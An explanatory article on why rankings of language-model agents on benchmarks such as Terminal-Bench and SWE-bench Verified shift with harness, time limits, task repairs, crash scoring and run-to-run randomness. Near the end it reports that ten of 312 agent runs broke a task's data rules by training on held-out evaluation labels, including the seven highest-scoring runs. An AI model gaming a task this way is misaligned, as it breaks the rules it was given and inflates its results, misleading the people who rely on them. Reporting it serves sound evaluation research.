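# Why rankings of language models on agent benchmarks change with the task, the domain and the crash rate

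## What an agent leaderboard ranks and when its order would be fixed

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks that a language model must carry out in several steps with tools, for instance by running commands, editing files or changing bookings in a database. A leaderboard scores the results and ranks the entries from best to worst. Zhu points out in *One Capability or Many?* (2026) that these rankings inform what organisations buy and what regulators scrutinise.

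The lists do not always agree. Two models can swap places (a rank reversal) when someone runs them with different surrounding software, repeats the test, changes the mix of tasks or counts attempts that were cut short differently, though these changes can also leave the order intact. Knowing what goes into the score behind a rank helps in judging how likely a given pair is to swap.

### From instruction to grade

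Terminal-Bench is a widely used benchmark of command-line tasks. Version 2.0 has 89 handmade tasks from fields such as system administration, security and scientific computing, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). One task, query-optimize, is to speed up a slow database query.

The task is stored as a folder containing an instruction, an environment and a test script. Harbor's *Overview* describes this format; Harbor is the framework people use to run these tasks. The environment is a container, an isolated miniature computer, with the database inside. A language model only produces text, so it needs a harness (some papers call it a scaffold), which consists of prompts, tools and control code that pass on the instruction, run the commands the model writes and return the output. The model might time the old query, inspect the tables, then write,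 time and save a new version.

The evaluation software copies the tests into the container only after this work ends, according to Terminal-Bench's *Tasks*, a guide to an older version of the format. The test runs the new query, measures its runtime and compares that with a threshold. Dong, Zhan and Hu describe this test in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) and object that the score then discards the measured runtime. A query that barely meets the threshold and a far faster one each count as one pass.

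An agent is a model together with its harness, as in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. Huang, in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026), writes that a leaderboard row also evaluates the stopping rule and the resource budget. A trial is one attempt at one task, and a run is one pass through all the tasks of a benchmark. Because a model's output varies between attempts, evaluators usually make several trials per task.

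Every Terminal-Bench task has a time limit, and a trial that reaches it is a timeout. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues found in *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) that timeouts ended more than half of the failed trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Timeouts accounted for 68% of failed trials in Anthropic's harness Claude Code and 18% in Google's Gemini CLI, but the two harnesses ran different models.

A crash is a trial that stops because something failed. The cause may be the agent's own output, such as a command the harness cannot parse, or the systems around it, such as a container that will not start. It isn't always clear which is at fault, and Harbor's error categories include one for undecided cases, according to the documentation of Marin, an open project for building language models. A model may also refuse a task. The term "unfinished trials" covers crashes, timeouts and refusals.

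### From trials to a rank

Agent leaderboards usually rank agents by success rate, the expected share of tasks that an agent solves in a single attempt, which papers also write as pass@1. Evaluators estimate it as the percentage of tasks solved, generally averaged over several runs, according to Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page.

The gaps between neighboring entries on a leaderboard can be tiny. On the Terminal-Bench leaderboard for version 2.1, with entries up to June 2026, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's harness Codex CLI is first with 83.4%, and Claude 5 Fable in Claude Code is second with 83.1%. The board's instructions call for five trials per task, or 445 per agent, so these scores correspond to 371 and 370 successes, a difference of one trial. The board lists a margin of about two points either side of both scores. Newer models have since passed them, but the gap at the top is still small. On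 Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), another board for the same tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 87.64% to 87.27%.

The Terminal-Bench board also lists GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Fable in Terminus 2, a harness that the Terminal-Bench team built to work with any model. Claude 5 Fable leads there, by 80.4% to 78.2%. This gap is also smaller than the reported margins of error, so neither order is secure. The board also ranks agents rather than models, so it gives little support for the claim that GPT-5.5 is the better model.

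An average over tasks also contains a choice of weights. Suppose the tasks fall into domains, groups of one kind such as security or data science. The score is then

S = Σ w_d (1 − c_d) q_d

where the sum runs over the domains d. The weight w_d is the domain's share of the overall score, and the weights add up to 1. The crash rate c_d is the share of the agent's trials in that domain that crash and score zero, and q_d is the success rate of the rest. If 10 of 100 trials crash and 60 of the other 90 succeed, c is 0.1, q is 0.667, and the domain adds its weight times 0.6. Huang uses the same sum without a separate crash term. When every task counts equally, w_d is just the fraction of tasks that come from the domain. It then depends on how many tasks of that kind the benchmark's builders happened to write.

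A change in any term can reorder two models. A new harness, a longer time limit or luck can change q. To see the effect of c, suppose one agent succeeds in 70% of the trials it completes, while a rival never crashes and succeeds in 65%. If evaluators score crashed trials as zero, the first agent falls behind once it crashes in slightly more than 7% of its trials. If they exclude crashed trials, it stays ahead. Changing the weights can also reorder models, but some leads hold under any choice of weights.

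### When the weights cannot change the order

Write s_d for an agent's score in domain d with crashes included, so that s_d = (1 − c_d) q_d. Agent A beats agent B under every weighting that gives each domain some weight if, and only if, A is at least as good in every domain and better in at least one. The "if" is simple arithmetic: a weighted sum of gaps is positive when none of them is negative and one is positive. For the "only if", suppose B is better somewhere. Put nearly all the weight on that domain and B wins. (If the two are equal everywhere, they tie.)

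This condition is Pareto dominance. Dong and colleagues use the term similarly, for a lead that holds at every exchange rate between quality and cost. The condition here applies to s_d, not q_d, so an agent can have the higher success rate on completed trials in every domain and still rank lower because of its crashes.

When each of two agents beats the other in at least one domain, neither dominates, and their order depends on how the domains are weighted. Suppose A scores 90 in coding and 50 in customer support, while B scores 70 and 60. If coding has weight w, A's total is 90w + 50(1 − w) and B's is 70w + 60(1 − w). The totals are equal at w = 1/3, where both agents score 63.3. With equal weights, A leads by 70 to 65. With a fifth of the weight on coding, B leads by 62 to 58. A firm with that mix of work should pick B, even if A ranks first on a public leaderboard that weights the domains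 equally.

Huang measures how safe such a lead is by the smallest change in weights that would eliminate it. The size of this change, called the distance here, is the weight removed plus the weight added. In the example, which starts from equal weights, a sixth of the total weight must move from coding to customer support to eliminate the lead, so the distance is 1/3. If A is strictly ahead in every domain, the distance is infinite.

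Dominance is harder to achieve when tasks are divided more finely. Reweighting single tasks can overturn any lead on Terminal-Bench unless the leader does at least as well as its rival on all 89 tasks, which is hard even for a much better agent. Broader groups don't guarantee dominance either. No model leads in every domain of *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in business software, though one model may still dominate another. Domain scores are also estimates, so a reversal in a domain with few tasks may be due to luck.

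### How far two rankings agree

Studies of leaderboards often compare whole lists, and express the agreement as a rank correlation. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Spearman's rho depends on how far each model moves. If m is the number of places a model moves between the lists and n is the number of models, then, without ties,

rho = 1 − 6 Σm² / (n³ − n)

Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs in the same order on both lists minus the share in opposite order. Suppose one board ranks five models P, Q, R, S, T. The table compares that order with four possible orders on another board.

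| Order on the other board | Σm² | Spearman's rho | Pairs reversed (of 10) | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R, S, T | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Q, P, R, S, T | 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 |
| P, Q, R, T, S | 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Q, R, P, S, T | 6 | 0.7 | 2 | 0.6 |

Swapping the top two models lowers rho exactly as much as swapping the bottom two, although only the swap at the top matters to someone who wants the best model. The drop is smaller in longer lists. With 20 models, rho stays above 0.99 when the top two change places.

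Published rankings can have a rho close to 1 even when some models change places. *ARE-bench* (2026), a test of agents on research work, ranked seven models with each of two language models as grader and found a rho of 0.9643 between the rankings. For seven models, that value means two neighbours swapped places, and it is the same wherever in the list they are. Buchanan and colleagues got a rho of 0.958 between rankings of 19 agents before and after repairs to Terminal-Bench, though some agents had moved by up to three places.

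Very few models need to change places to lower a rank correlation. The Terminal-Bench board lists six models both in their vendor's harness and in Terminus 2. The two orders have a rho of 0.77 and a tau of 0.6, with three of fifteen pairs reversed. One reversal is between the top two models. The other two involve Gemini 3 Pro, which is last of the six in Gemini CLI and fourth in Terminus 2.

The coefficient also depends on how far apart the models' scores were to begin with. Dong and colleagues took the top 30 entries on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug fixes in real code repositories, and corrected their results with stricter tests. Tau between the old and corrected orders was only 0.51. But about as many adjacent entries swapped places when they deleted the same share of passes at random. The entries were so close that any change of this size would have reordered them. A low correlation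 among closely matched models is therefore weak evidence that two tests measure different things. Similarly, a high correlation across models of widely varying ability is little help to a buyer choosing between the top two.

### A general ability or one set of conditions

If a leaderboard is a noisy measure of a mostly general ability, its order should carry over to other tasks. But the order may hold only for the tasks, harness, time limit and grader used to produce it.

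The case for a general ability rests on correlations between scores on different benchmarks. Zhu analysed 96 model configurations with scores on all of twelve benchmarks, which the firm Artificial Analysis had run under a single harness. The average Spearman correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79, and a single weighted combination of the scores accounted for 79.4% of their variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) similarly reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks, but its scores also come from Artificial Analysis, so it is hardly independent confirmation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each language model a single capability number, which predicts benchmark scores well. The paper still says that two models could rank in a different order on, say, coding than on multimodal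 understanding.

Some of this shared variance arises because newer models tend to be better at everything. In Zhu's data, release date explains about half of the variation in the leading factor, but it doesn't help much in choosing between two models released a month apart. Zhu also predicted scores on four benchmarks of paid work and tool use, each time from the other eleven benchmarks. Several factors gave somewhat better predictions than one with linear methods, which fitted best, but worse predictions with tree-based methods. One factor clearly dominates, but there is probably some further structure in the scores.

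A ranking can also stay the same when the scoring rule changes. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analysis, eleven alternative formulas kept the same leader and the same top three, with rho at 0.98 or higher. But these formulas reuse the same trials, so the result doesn't show whether the ranking would hold with a different harness or task mix.

Rankings from different benchmarks agree more when the benchmarks are more similar, which is the most telling support for the view that conditions determine the order. *AgentVQA* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work from images, correlates only moderately with general tests, with rho between 0.44 and 0.67 for three of them on samples of 150 to 250 questions. But the correlation between its spatial planning tasks and an interactive benchmark of the same kind is 0.895 over twelve models.

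The choice of grader can also change the order. When Huang re-analysed results for four older web agents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first when human experts graded the results, but GPT-4o ranked first when GPT-4o-mini did. Scores can also vary with the mode of a test. In the telecom domain of tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, o4-mini's success rate ranged from 42.1% to 98.9% across four modes. Such a change in one model's score would reorder the models only if the others gained less from the easier modes.

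If a general ability determines which of two models ranks higher, the leader should stay ahead when an evaluator changes the harness, the grader or the domain, even if the models are similar in age and score. If the conditions determine the order, changing the domain or harness should produce reversals that are larger than the scatter between repeated runs and that recur when someone repeats the comparison. A leaderboard where each model appears in only one harness cannot distinguish these possibilities. Huang notes that a claim about the model alone requires several harnesses per model and several models per harness.

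## Fixing the harness, the time limit and the task version

A comparison of two models usually starts from their published scores. Each score comes from running a model in a particular harness, under particular limits, on a particular version of the tasks. If the harness, limits or task version differ, the gap between the scores may have little to do with the models.

Testing both models under the same conditions removes only part of the problem. Write the score of model m in harness h as

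s(m, h) = a_m + b_h + g_mh

where a_m is what the model contributes in any harness, b_h is the lift the harness gives to every model, and g_mh is the extra gain or loss from this particular pairing. The gap between models A and B in a shared harness is then

s(A, h) − s(B, h) = (a_A − a_B) + (g_Ah − g_Bh)

When two models share a harness, the general lift b_h cancels out of the difference between their scores, but the pairing terms do not. If those terms are large compared with the difference between the models, the order may change in another harness. The same applies to a shared time limit or task version. In published experiments, switching harness has changed the gap between two models by between a fraction of a point and more than 30 points.

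Before comparing models, an evaluator should fix the harness, including its version and prompt, and the versions of the tasks and their tests. The evaluator should also fix the limits on time, memory, tool calls and output length. The model's settings should stay fixed too, such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each word, and the reasoning effort, which controls how much it reasons before acting.

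### What repairing 28 tasks did to the ranking

Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, automated audits and attempts to cheat its tests before release. Within months, users had filed more than 50 reports of faulty tasks. Buchanan and colleagues, at Stanford and Cornell, then used AI agents to help audit all 89 tasks. One agent gathered the task files, the logs of earlier trials and the users' reports. A second labelled the fault and drafted a repair, and a third challenged that label and ran the task's reference solution, which should pass. Human maintainers made the final decisions. This was necessary because only 57.1% of the tasks the agents flagged were repaired, and the agents missed more than a quarter of the repaired tasks.

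The maintainers repaired 28 tasks, some of which had more than one fault, and released the result as Terminal-Bench 2.1. In 16 tasks, the instruction and the test disagreed. Twelve had broken because something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package or a web page. Eight had a problem with the environment, often too little memory or time. In query-optimize, the slow-query task, the test required the agent to leave every byte of the database file unchanged, but the instruction didn't mention this requirement until the maintainers added it.

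The table gives the share of trials that passed before and after the repairs, across all the agents, for seven of the 28 tasks.

| Task | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| caffe-cifar-10 | 5.0% | 69.2% |
| polyglot-rust-c | 5.0% | 66.7% |
| sam-cell-seg | 0.0% | 53.3% |
| torch-tensor-parallelism | 15.0% | 66.7% |
| query-optimize | 50.0% | 43.3% |
| overfull-hbox | 53.3% | 36.7% |

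The first five tasks account for 62.7% of the total change. Agents had often solved them correctly, but the old tests rejected the solutions. In overfull-hbox, by contrast, a broken setup had let the old test accept wrong answers. Pass rates rose on 17 tasks, fell on ten and stayed the same on one, though the smaller shifts may be due to chance. Across all 89 tasks, the changes raise the average agent's score by about four points.

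That average hides large differences between agents. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions and fitted a line to the scores:

new score = 2.1 + 1.04 × old score

An agent that scored 60% on version 2.0 would be expected to score 64.5% on version 2.1. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained 12.1 points, far more than expected and the largest rise in the Terminal-Bench team's release note, and climbed three places. GPT-5.4 in Codex scored lower than expected. The two weakest agents, both under 40% on the old version, scored lower on the new one than they had before. Nineteen of the repaired tasks were rated hard, so making them solvable did little for agents that rarely solve hard tasks.

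The rankings before and after the repairs have a Spearman correlation of 0.958. Buchanan and colleagues resampled tasks to get a 95% interval of 0.881 to 0.979. For 19 agents without ties, a correlation of 0.958 means that the squared changes in rank add up to about 48. No agent moved more than three places, so at least six moved. The repairs left the broad order intact, but the changes are a good reason to distrust the order of adjacent agents on version 2.0. Some of the changes may also be due to chance, since the repaired tasks needed new trials.

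A repair can also favour one harness. Z.ai, the company that makes the GLM models, had already published its own corrected version of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Its changes to the environments, such as installing a program that Claude Code crashed without, raised Claude Opus 4.5's score in that harness from 52.4% to 57.9%. Z.ai also added a note to five tasks telling the agent that it could not read images directly, which is bad advice for a model that can. Version 2.1 contains no harness-specific changes.

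### More time closes some gaps and widens others

At the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus 2, and GPT-5.4 mini scored about 30 points higher. When Buchanan and colleagues let agents work for up to 32 times as long, the gap closed for GPT-5.4 and shrank to 5 points for GPT-5.4 mini. The harness mostly affected how fast the models worked, rather than what they could do. In an earlier abstract of the study, the researchers call the harness effect "wall-clock-bound rather than capability-bound".

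Timeouts, which account for more than half of all failed trials, also affect some agents much more than others. In Terminus 2, they were the main kind of failure for GPT-5.4 mini and the open models Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 9B. A ranking at the standard limit therefore penalises these agents for being slow. That penalty is reasonable for a company that needs a fix within ten minutes, but not for one that leaves agents running overnight.

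Under the longest time limit, few runs timed out except those of the small Qwen models, but the smaller open models still left many tasks unsolved. Replacing the old tasks with the repaired ones moved GLM 5.1 ahead of GPT-5.4 in the share of tasks solved in at least one trial. GLM 5.1 solved eight more tasks than before, while GPT-5.4's result barely changed.

More time can also widen a gap between models. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, gave agents four scientific tasks, such as estimating the redshift of galaxies from images. In each task, the agent could find and run a published specialist model. The experiment varied five things:

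- the information in the prompt, from nothing extra to a full recipe
- whether the agent reasoned in writing and kept that reasoning
- how strongly the prompt asked it to check its answer
- the time limit, which was 5, 10 or 20 minutes
- the size of the model, with three sizes of Qwen3.5

Running every combination five times on each task took 8,640 trials. The main measure was how much of the gap between the language model alone and the specialist model an agent closed, on the three tasks where the specialist was better. With more time, a larger share of trials finished for all three models, but the average score of finished trials rose for the largest model and fell for the two smaller ones. Wiedmann and colleagues suggest that a weaker model may use the extra time to continue an unproductive approach until it has something to submit. The pattern largely held when they compared only configurations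 that finished under every time limit.

The information in the prompt had the largest effect of the five. Changing it shifted the average score by 1.5 to 1.9 times the typical spread between identical trials, depending on the task, while changing the size of the model shifted it by 0.2 to 1.3 times that spread. Two teams that give agents different hints therefore cannot compare their scores. These figures do not show that prompts generally matter more than models, because the prompts ranged from no help at all to a full recipe, whereas the three models came from one family. When Wiedmann and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit had the largest effect, so one model's sensitivity to the limit may not carry over to another.

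### Reversals between harnesses and temperatures

The pairing terms are easiest to see when several models run in the same two harnesses. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open models this way on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified: Mistral's large coding model Devstral-2, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, and DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for agentic coding. They used nano-agent, a minimal harness they wrote themselves, and R2E-Gym, which has more features. Each model ran at its recommended temperature and at 0, where it always picks the most likely next word. The scores are averages of ten runs.

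| Model | Temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 (recommended) | 63.5% | 34.9% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 (recommended) | 31.4% | 34.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 (recommended) | 16.4% | 23.9% |
| Devstral-2 | 0 | 63.8% | 35.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 0 | 20.4% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 16.4% | 22.3% |

At the recommended temperatures, Devstral-2 leads DeepSWE-preview by 32.1 points in nano-agent but by only 0.5 in R2E-Gym, which is effectively a tie. Switching from nano-agent to R2E-Gym lowers Devstral-2's score by 28.6 points and raises DeepSWE-preview's by 3.0. The limit on tool calls may be part of the reason, since nano-agent allows 500 calls per trial and R2E-Gym only 100. However, the harnesses also differ in other ways, and the experiment did not vary this limit separately.

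Lower in the R2E-Gym ranking, DeepSWE-preview beats Qwen3-32B by 10.5 points at the recommended temperatures but loses to it by 3.1 points at temperature 0. Each score comes from ten runs, and the 3.1-point gap is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. In nano-agent, DeepSWE-preview leads at both settings. Setting every model to temperature 0 can put some at a disadvantage, since in R2E-Gym it lowers DeepSWE-preview's score by 15.2 points but does not lower Devstral-2's.

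At the recommended temperatures, Qwen3-32B gains 7.5 points from the switch to R2E-Gym, more than twice as much as DeepSWE-preview, even though DeepSWE-preview's developers trained it there. So knowing which harness a model was trained in is a poor guide to which pairing will do well.

Adding a harness can also change the order. In *CryptoBench* (2025), Guo, Huang and colleagues asked models questions about cryptocurrency markets, first directly, using versions with online access, and then inside SmolAgent, a harness with a web-browsing tool. Of the nine models tested both ways, GPT-5 ranked first on simple look-up questions when asked directly, with 58.8%. In SmolAgent it scored 35.6% and came fourth, behind Grok-4, Grok-4 Fast and Qwen3-Max. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from last to sixth. Spearman's rho between the two orders is 0.68. The benchmark has only 50 questions a month, spread over four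 categories, so the order of models with close scores means little, but GPT-5's 23-point drop is harder to attribute to the small sample.

### Why three frameworks hardly moved the scores

Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Guardian Agent Bench*. They ran six models in three commercial or widely used harnesses, LlamaIndex, LangChain and Vectara. (Most of the team works at Vectara.) The benchmark has 580 office and customer-service scenarios in which an agent must call the right tools and give a correct answer. They report that the choice of harness changes a model's score by at most 2 to 3 points. Their overall scores mostly support this, though DeepSeek-V3.2's score varies by 3.7 points.

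| Model | LlamaIndex | LangChain | Vectara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 | 74.8 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 72.3 | 73.8 | 71.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 70.8 | 69.7 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.8 | 67.7 | 68.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.1 | 68.3 | 65.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.2 | 66.7 | 63.0 |

Claude Opus 4.5 ranks first and DeepSeek-V3.2 last in all three harnesses. Only neighbouring models swap places, with GPT-5.2 Pro overtaking Gemini-3-Pro in Vectara and GPT-OSS-120B overtaking Qwen3-Max in LangChain. With 580 scenarios, a score near 70% has a sampling error of about two points, so these swaps may be due to chance.

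Changing the harness can shift the gap between two models more than it shifts either model's score, because one model can gain while the other loses. GPT-5.2 Pro leads DeepSeek-V3.2 by 3.0 points in LangChain and by 9.1 in Vectara. A lead larger than the quoted harness effect of "2 to 3 points" may therefore still depend on the harness.

Still, these effects are far smaller than the ones on SWE-bench Verified, most likely because the harnesses had little to do. Naik and colleagues gave each model the same system prompt, tools and request in all three harnesses. The tools returned prepared answers, and the scenarios needed only about two rounds of tool calls on average. They also removed scenarios with several equally valid solutions. A harness matters more when it has to manage a long history, recover from failed commands and finish before a time limit, as on Terminal-Bench.

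Naik and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation but do not test it. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.3 on scenarios with one round of calls and 51.2 on those with seven, but these figures are averages over the three harnesses, so they do not show whether the differences between harnesses grow as the work gets longer.

Long tasks don't always produce large effects either. Conn (2026) points out in *DeltaSelect* that changing the harness on Terminal-Bench 2.1 moved GPT-5.5 by 5.1 points and Claude Opus 4.7 by 2.8. Buchanan and colleagues also cite a finding by the benchmark's creators that the harness matters less than the model on average. But that average is not much use for comparing a particular pair of models, because a 5-point effect can reverse a two-point lead but not a 20-point one.

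### One neutral harness or each model's own

An evaluator can run every model in the same harness or run each model in the harness that suits it best. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* for a shared harness whenever the aim is to compare models.

Details of the harness can change a score even when the model stays the same. One function-calling benchmark gives the model a prompt of about 200 words, whereas the general-purpose harness smolagents uses about 2,000, including worked examples and a planning procedure. If a model writes a tool call with a stray comma, a strict parser records a failure, while a lenient one repairs the call. When the history exceeds the model's context window, some harnesses drop the oldest messages and others summarise them.

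Zhu and colleagues would hold all such mechanisms constant, along with an environment that evaluators can reset to the same state. Each benchmark would keep its own instructions, tools and subject matter. They compare this to testing two wings in the same wind tunnel instead of on different aircraft.

Zhu and colleagues respond to the objection that a standard harness would slow down innovation. They say it would apply only to controlled comparisons, and companies could go on improving the harnesses in their products. Vendors tune those harnesses for their own models. If a product such as Claude Code were used for every model, as others suggest, a rival model's score would partly reflect how well it works with a harness designed for a different model.

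The more serious objection is that a controlled test is unrealistic, because it leaves out the changing websites and custom-built harnesses of real use. Zhu and colleagues answer that an examination is also artificial, and that a candidate who fails it is unlikely to succeed in practice. The SWE-bench Verified results are evidence against this. Devstral-2 solves about a third of the tasks in R2E-Gym and almost two thirds in nano-agent. An evaluator who had chosen R2E-Gym as the standard would have rated it level with DeepSWE-preview, although it solves twice as many tasks as DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent.

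The wind tunnel comparison works if the pairing terms, meaning the effects specific to each combination of model and harness, are small. If they are large, using a single standard harness makes scores reproducible, but the resulting ranking is still specific to that harness.

Testing each model in its own harness makes sense because people buy and use agents, not bare models. Conn argues that developers care about the harness they will actually work with, and advises them to measure a fresh baseline in that exact harness and version. But a model may win because of its vendor's engineering, which doesn't help someone who plans to put the model into their own harness. Comparisons also need a rule for choosing each model's best harness, because a team that tries five and reports the highest score has more chances to get lucky than a team that tries one.

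The right harness and time limit depend on the decision being made. A buyer choosing between Codex and Claude Code should test those products, with the time limit the work allows. A company building its own harness should run both models in that harness. The most convincing evidence that one model is better in general is a lead that holds in several shared harnesses and when each model runs in its vendor's own, with time limits long enough that speed does not decide the result.

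### The limits and version numbers of Terminal-Bench 4.0

For version 2.1, the Terminal-Bench maintainers changed their time-limit policy and raised only the limits that were too tight, to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the test needed. This kept tasks close to their intended difficulty, but speed remained a large part of the score.

For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team ran the tasks with far more time, memory and computing power than agents should need, then chose settings low enough to be practical but high enough not to affect the scores. They took this method from an Anthropic experiment on memory limits. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. Speed therefore affects rankings much less on version 4.0 than on version 2.1.

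The limit on output length can also affect results. Most of the remaining errors are refusals and trials in which the model exceeded its maximum output length. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes reached that maximum and sometimes the time limit. It used 21.6 billion tokens (pieces of text) in its leaderboard run, against 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The team had not turned on a setting that allows longer outputs and might have helped, so Sonnet 5's rank is partly a result of that choice.

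The team also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight. It removed two because they had become too easy. The team counts a task as too easy when every model in the latest generation of every family solves it in five out of five trials. Removing such a task cannot reorder those models, since they all lose the same number of successes, but it lowers their percentages, so scores on versions 3.0 and 4.0 are not comparable. The team removed two other tasks because models refused them, and two because their solutions were public. Removing these four can change the order if only some models refused the task or had seen the solution.

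Terminal-Bench version numbers now show evaluators which old results they can keep. Each of the three parts of a number such as 4.0.0 has its own rule.

| Part that increases | Typical change | What to do with old trials |
|---|---|---|
| First | New tasks, a changed prompt, different time or memory limits | Rerun them |
| Second | A corrected test or a retuned grader | Grade the saved results again |
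| Third | Documentation, or pinning a software package to a fixed version | Reuse the scores |

Regrading takes far fewer resources than rerunning, but it is possible only if the evaluator has kept what the agents produced, and valid only if nothing the agents could see or use has changed. The update from 2.0 to 2.1 predates the rule. The maintainers changed instructions, environments and resource limits, so today the update would require a new first number, and old trials would need rerunning.

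## Repeating runs to separate a real gap from luck

Two runs of the same agent usually give different scores, even with the same harness, limits and task version, so a lead between two agents can come from luck alone. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a lead of 0.054 between two agent configurations on five tasks. A single task, on which one configuration scored 0.300 higher, accounted for all of it. When Jarmak then ran each configuration three times, the lead fell to 0.0035 and the difference on that task fell to zero.

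### Why identical runs differ

At any temperature above 0, a model picks each token partly at random. Even at temperature 0, which should make its output repeatable, the output varies in practice because computers round the results of arithmetic. The rounding depends on the order of the operations, which changes with the hardware and with the other requests a server is processing at the same time. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

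Once two runs differ by one token, the model is working from different text in each, so it may write a different command, get different output and take a different approach. Bjarnason and colleagues give an example in which Qwen3-32B, running in nano-agent at temperature 0, made two attempts at changing the Paginator class in Django, a web framework. The class splits long lists into pages. The first 93 tokens of the two runs were identical, but then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file whose path it had assumed. It found the right file but inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the syntax, and it failed. The second run searched the whole directory, looked at more of the code, found the right place and passed.

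One pair of runs cannot prove that token 94 decided the outcome, since the runs could also have gone different ways at many later points. But runs typically diverge this early. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position of the first difference was token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0, so temperature 0 delays the split but doesn't prevent it.

Grading can also add some variation. In *Accelerate Bench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked agents to make scientific programs run faster, then graded 173 of the finished programs two more times without changing them. Ten passed one of these two gradings and failed the other, in some cases because the tests use fresh inputs each time. For GPT-6 Astra, regrading accounted for about a third of the variance between runs, but this estimate comes from only three runs and is very imprecise.

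### How far scores move between runs

Bjarnason and colleagues ran twelve configurations of model, harness and temperature ten times each, for a total of 60,000 trials. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. DeepSWE-preview, for example, averaged 31.4% in nano-agent at its recommended temperature, but someone who ran it only once could have reported a score as low as 28.8% or as high as 32.4%.

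Temperature 0 did not reduce the spread. The standard deviation was higher than at the recommended temperature for four of the six pairings of model and harness, and the same for the other two. A standard deviation estimated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter, so the increases may be due to chance.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows how to estimate this spread more accurately from the results on individual tasks. If an agent solves task i with probability p_i, and the trials are independent, the standard deviation between runs is

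s = √( average of p_i(1 − p_i) / N )

where N is the number of tasks. A task that the agent always solves or always fails adds nothing to s, and a task it solves half the time adds the most. It follows that s cannot exceed 2.2 points on a benchmark of 500 tasks, but it can reach 5.3 points on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Wang compares the two methods on 100 tasks with a 50% chance of success and five runs. They give the same answer on average, but the variance of the estimate is about 500 times larger when it comes from the five total scores. An evaluator who keeps only the totals therefore has a very poor idea of s.

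The number of borderline tasks, which a model passes in some runs and fails in others, differs widely between benchmarks. In *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, GLM-5.1 had mixed results on 16 of 32 test cases across five identical runs. The team had chosen a mid-range model to expose this variation. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests whether models can operate particle physics software, ran ten models on its tasks five times. Only 17.5% of the model-task combinations had mixed results.

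### Fifty-two attempts at the same task

A benchmark score averages over many tasks, which evens out much of the luck. A team that uses an agent for one job doesn't get this averaging, because each run is a single trial. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied one such task in *Identical Runs, Different Results*. The agent receives working code that trains a model to predict whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and it has to improve the predictions. The score is the chance that the trained model ranks a late flight above a punctual one, measured on a million flights the agent never sees. The original code scores 0.7148.

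The main experiment paired three harnesses (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two models (GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash) and ran each of the six agents 52 times. Their average scores ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a spread of 0.0095. The typical standard deviation between runs of one agent was 0.0107, so the variation from luck was larger than the gap between the best and worst agents. Retraining from the same finished code changed the score by only about 0.0002, so almost all the variation came from differences in the code the agents wrote.

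Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka then calculated that if a team compares two harnesses on the same model by averaging three runs of each, the worse harness comes out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible draws, depending on the pair.

A larger difference was easier to establish. In another 156 runs, the same three harnesses scored 0.0091 higher on average with GLM-5.3 than with the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash. This gap is 7.1 times its standard error, so it is almost certainly not due to chance. Even so, if each model had been run only once, the smaller one would have scored higher 28% of the time. The gain was 0.0152 in pi and about 0.006 in each of the other two harnesses.

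These figures exclude runs that broke the task's data rules, for example by training on the labelled data meant for evaluation. Ten of the 312 runs in the main experiment broke these rules, including the seven with the highest scores. Counting them would hardly change the spread between the agents' averages, but a team that simply kept the highest-scoring run would choose one that broke the rules.

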